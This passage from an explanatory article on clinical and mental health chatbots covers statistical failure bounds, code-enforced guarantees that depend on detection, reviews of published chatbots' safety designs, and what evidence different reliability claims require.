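A bound on how often failures occur in ordinary use doesn't cover deliberate manipulation, because a manipulative user searches for wording that causes a failure. If one wording in 10,000 makes the assistant give a forbidden dose, such a user can keep trying until they find it, or copy it from someone else. Brodeur and colleagues think their patients were probably less likely to try this because the patients knew a physician was watching.

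### What code can ensure

Code can guarantee some behaviors without any sampling, provided it runs correctly. In a conversation, though, most of these guarantees apply only after the system has detected something.

| What code can ensure | What the system must first detect |
|---|---|
| The exact urgent direction follows any recorded temperature above 38.0 °C | The temperature in "38,6", "101.5" or "nearly 39" |
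| No reply contains a dose outside the clinic's list | A dose in words, such as "take two more tablets" |
| The conversation goes to a nurse's queue if the patient reports chest pain | Chest pain in "it feels like someone is sitting on me" |

If the direction always follows detection, then

*P*(direction sent | emergency) = *P*(detected | emergency)

The code guarantees the message once an emergency is detected, but the system as a whole can be no more reliable than the detection step. If a model does the detecting, the clinic can only put a statistical bound on how often emergencies are missed. A clinic should therefore concentrate its testing on detection. To claim that the system misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, the clinic needs to test it on about 299 varied emergencies in patients' own words and find no misses.

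A safer design for doses would have the model choose an entry from the clinic's list and let code insert the text of that entry. Code could then reject any other reply that contains a number or a word such as "tablet". This would block some harmless replies, and a listed dose could still be wrong for a patient with liver disease.

A handover also depends on someone being there to receive it. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed about their appointments in the AMIE study, they reported having had no chance to read the chat or its summary beforehand. Code can put a conversation in a queue, but it can't make a nurse open it. If nobody responds within a set time, code can send the patient an emergency number.

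Testing and guarantees by construction can also work together. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs. Suppose instead that logical analysis proves the program correct except in a region that accounts for a share *w* of its use. If *pᵣ* is the failure rate within that region, the overall rate is

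*p* = *w* × *pᵣ*

Suppose 90% of patients enter their temperature in a number field that code handles alone, and the other 10% describe it in a message that a model has to interpret. If 300 tests without a failure put an upper limit of 1% on the second group's failure rate, the limit for this step across all patients is 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%. Testing the two groups together would take about 2,995 conversations without a failure to reach the same limit. The calculation holds only if the 10% figure is accurate, and the code can't detect a misread thermometer.

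### What published chatbots rely on

Most published mental health chatbots rely on methods that make the intended behavior more likely but don't guarantee it. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of generative chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Twelve used fine-tuning and nine reported prompt engineering as a safety measure. Four used retrieval, and only a few combined the model with filters, risk classifiers or fixed rules.

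HopeBot used GPT-3.5 Turbo with a prompt that specified the order and scoring of the PHQ-9 questions and discouraged the model from leaving the script. When testers sent simulated suicidal messages, it responded with general reassurance and didn't direct them to emergency care. Another system in the review used software to detect high-risk topics, then bypassed ChatGPT and sent a fixed reply with crisis lines. This design guarantees the reply, but only when the software detects the topic.

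The generative version of Woebot had more layers. One classifier checked each message, a search retrieved text from a curated library, and other classifiers checked the reply before the user saw it. The developers tested it with up to 42 simulated users and found no clinical advice, diagnoses or offensive language. Even if these were 42 independent tests, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 6.9%. In the trial that followed, the team recorded four undesired replies, including one that approved of being hungover, but no serious harm. The trial counted a wider range of faults than the first test, so the two results don't contradict each other.

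Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that layered systems appeared to outperform simpler ones. This is plausible, but the studies used different models, users and tests, so their results can't be compared fairly. Only two studies reported formal monitoring of adverse events, and none defined what counted as one. Five excluded people with suicidal thoughts. Close monitoring can also make a safer system look worse. Clinicians who supervised every reply from the chatbot Therabot had to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice 13 times, but a study of an unsupervised chatbot would have had no such count to report.

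Proposals for better designs also need testing. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*, by Boit and Patil, describes a design that combines risk detection, retrieval, an output filter and oversight by therapists. They present it as a conceptual framework and call for a comparison with a simpler chatbot.

### When following the protocol is wrong

Suppose a patient with a catheter has a temperature of 37.8 °C and clearly answers no to all three questions. Following step 5 of the fever protocol, the assistant tells her to keep monitoring. But she took paracetamol an hour ago, which may be hiding a fever, and the protocol doesn't include a question about medicines. The assistant has passed every test on the checklist, but its reassurance may still be dangerous.

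Retrieval and examples can't correct a flaw in the protocol, because both repeat what the clinicians wrote. They will reproduce an outdated threshold as reliably as a current one. A protocol can also be sound for most patients but wrong for a particular one. Research on human therapists has found that closer adherence to a protocol doesn't reliably lead to better outcomes.

Departing from a standard procedure can therefore be reasonable. Physicians who rated AMIE's conversations judged leaving out family history acceptable in 43 of 98 cases. Boit and Patil note that early scripted chatbots often gave users the same generic encouragement regardless of their circumstances. HopeBot's failure may be a more serious example. An instruction not to leave the questionnaire could make it harder for a model to respond to a suicidal message, though the review doesn't establish that this caused the failure.

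Giving the model general permission to depart from the protocol would bring back the softened warnings and early advice that the protocol is meant to prevent. For triage, a clinic can allow departures in one direction only. The state machine and the model each assign a level of urgency, and code uses the higher one:

urgency = max(*u*(protocol), *u*(model))

If the patient mentions the paracetamol, the model can raise the outcome from monitoring to a same-day call. It can't lower an urgent direction, even if the patient says she feels fine. This leads to more unnecessary referrals, so clinicians should regularly review the model's departures from the protocol. If the same reason keeps appearing, the protocol probably needs another question. This rule is less useful in therapy, where challenging a belief and listening for longer can't be ranked by urgency.

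To learn whether patients are better off with the assistant, a clinic needs to compare outcomes, such as missed infections and unnecessary hospital visits, between patients who use it and similar patients who receive the usual care. Adherence tests don't measure these outcomes.

### Claims and the evidence they need

The table applies these distinctions to claims that a clinic might make about its assistant.

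| Claim | Evidence needed | Do few-shot examples and RAG supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant follows the protocol more often than it did before" | Repeated tests of both versions on the same cases | They may cause the improvement, but the clinic has to measure it |
| "The assistant used our current protocol" | A record of the text in the prompt, and a check that the reply follows it | RAG can supply the text, but not the check |
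| "The same message always gets the same reply" | A stored reply that code selects by exact match | No |
| "At most 1% of emergencies miss the urgent direction" | About 299 independent, realistic emergencies with no failures, and no changes since | No |
| "Once the record shows a temperature above 38.0 °C, the patient gets our exact words" | Code that sends the message, with tests of that code | No |
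| "No reply contains an unlisted dose" | Code that inserts listed doses and blocks all other dose wording | No |
| "Every patient with a fever gets the right direction" | None available, because detection can fail; the clinic can claim only a bound | No |
| "Patients do better with the assistant" | A trial that compares patients' outcomes | No |
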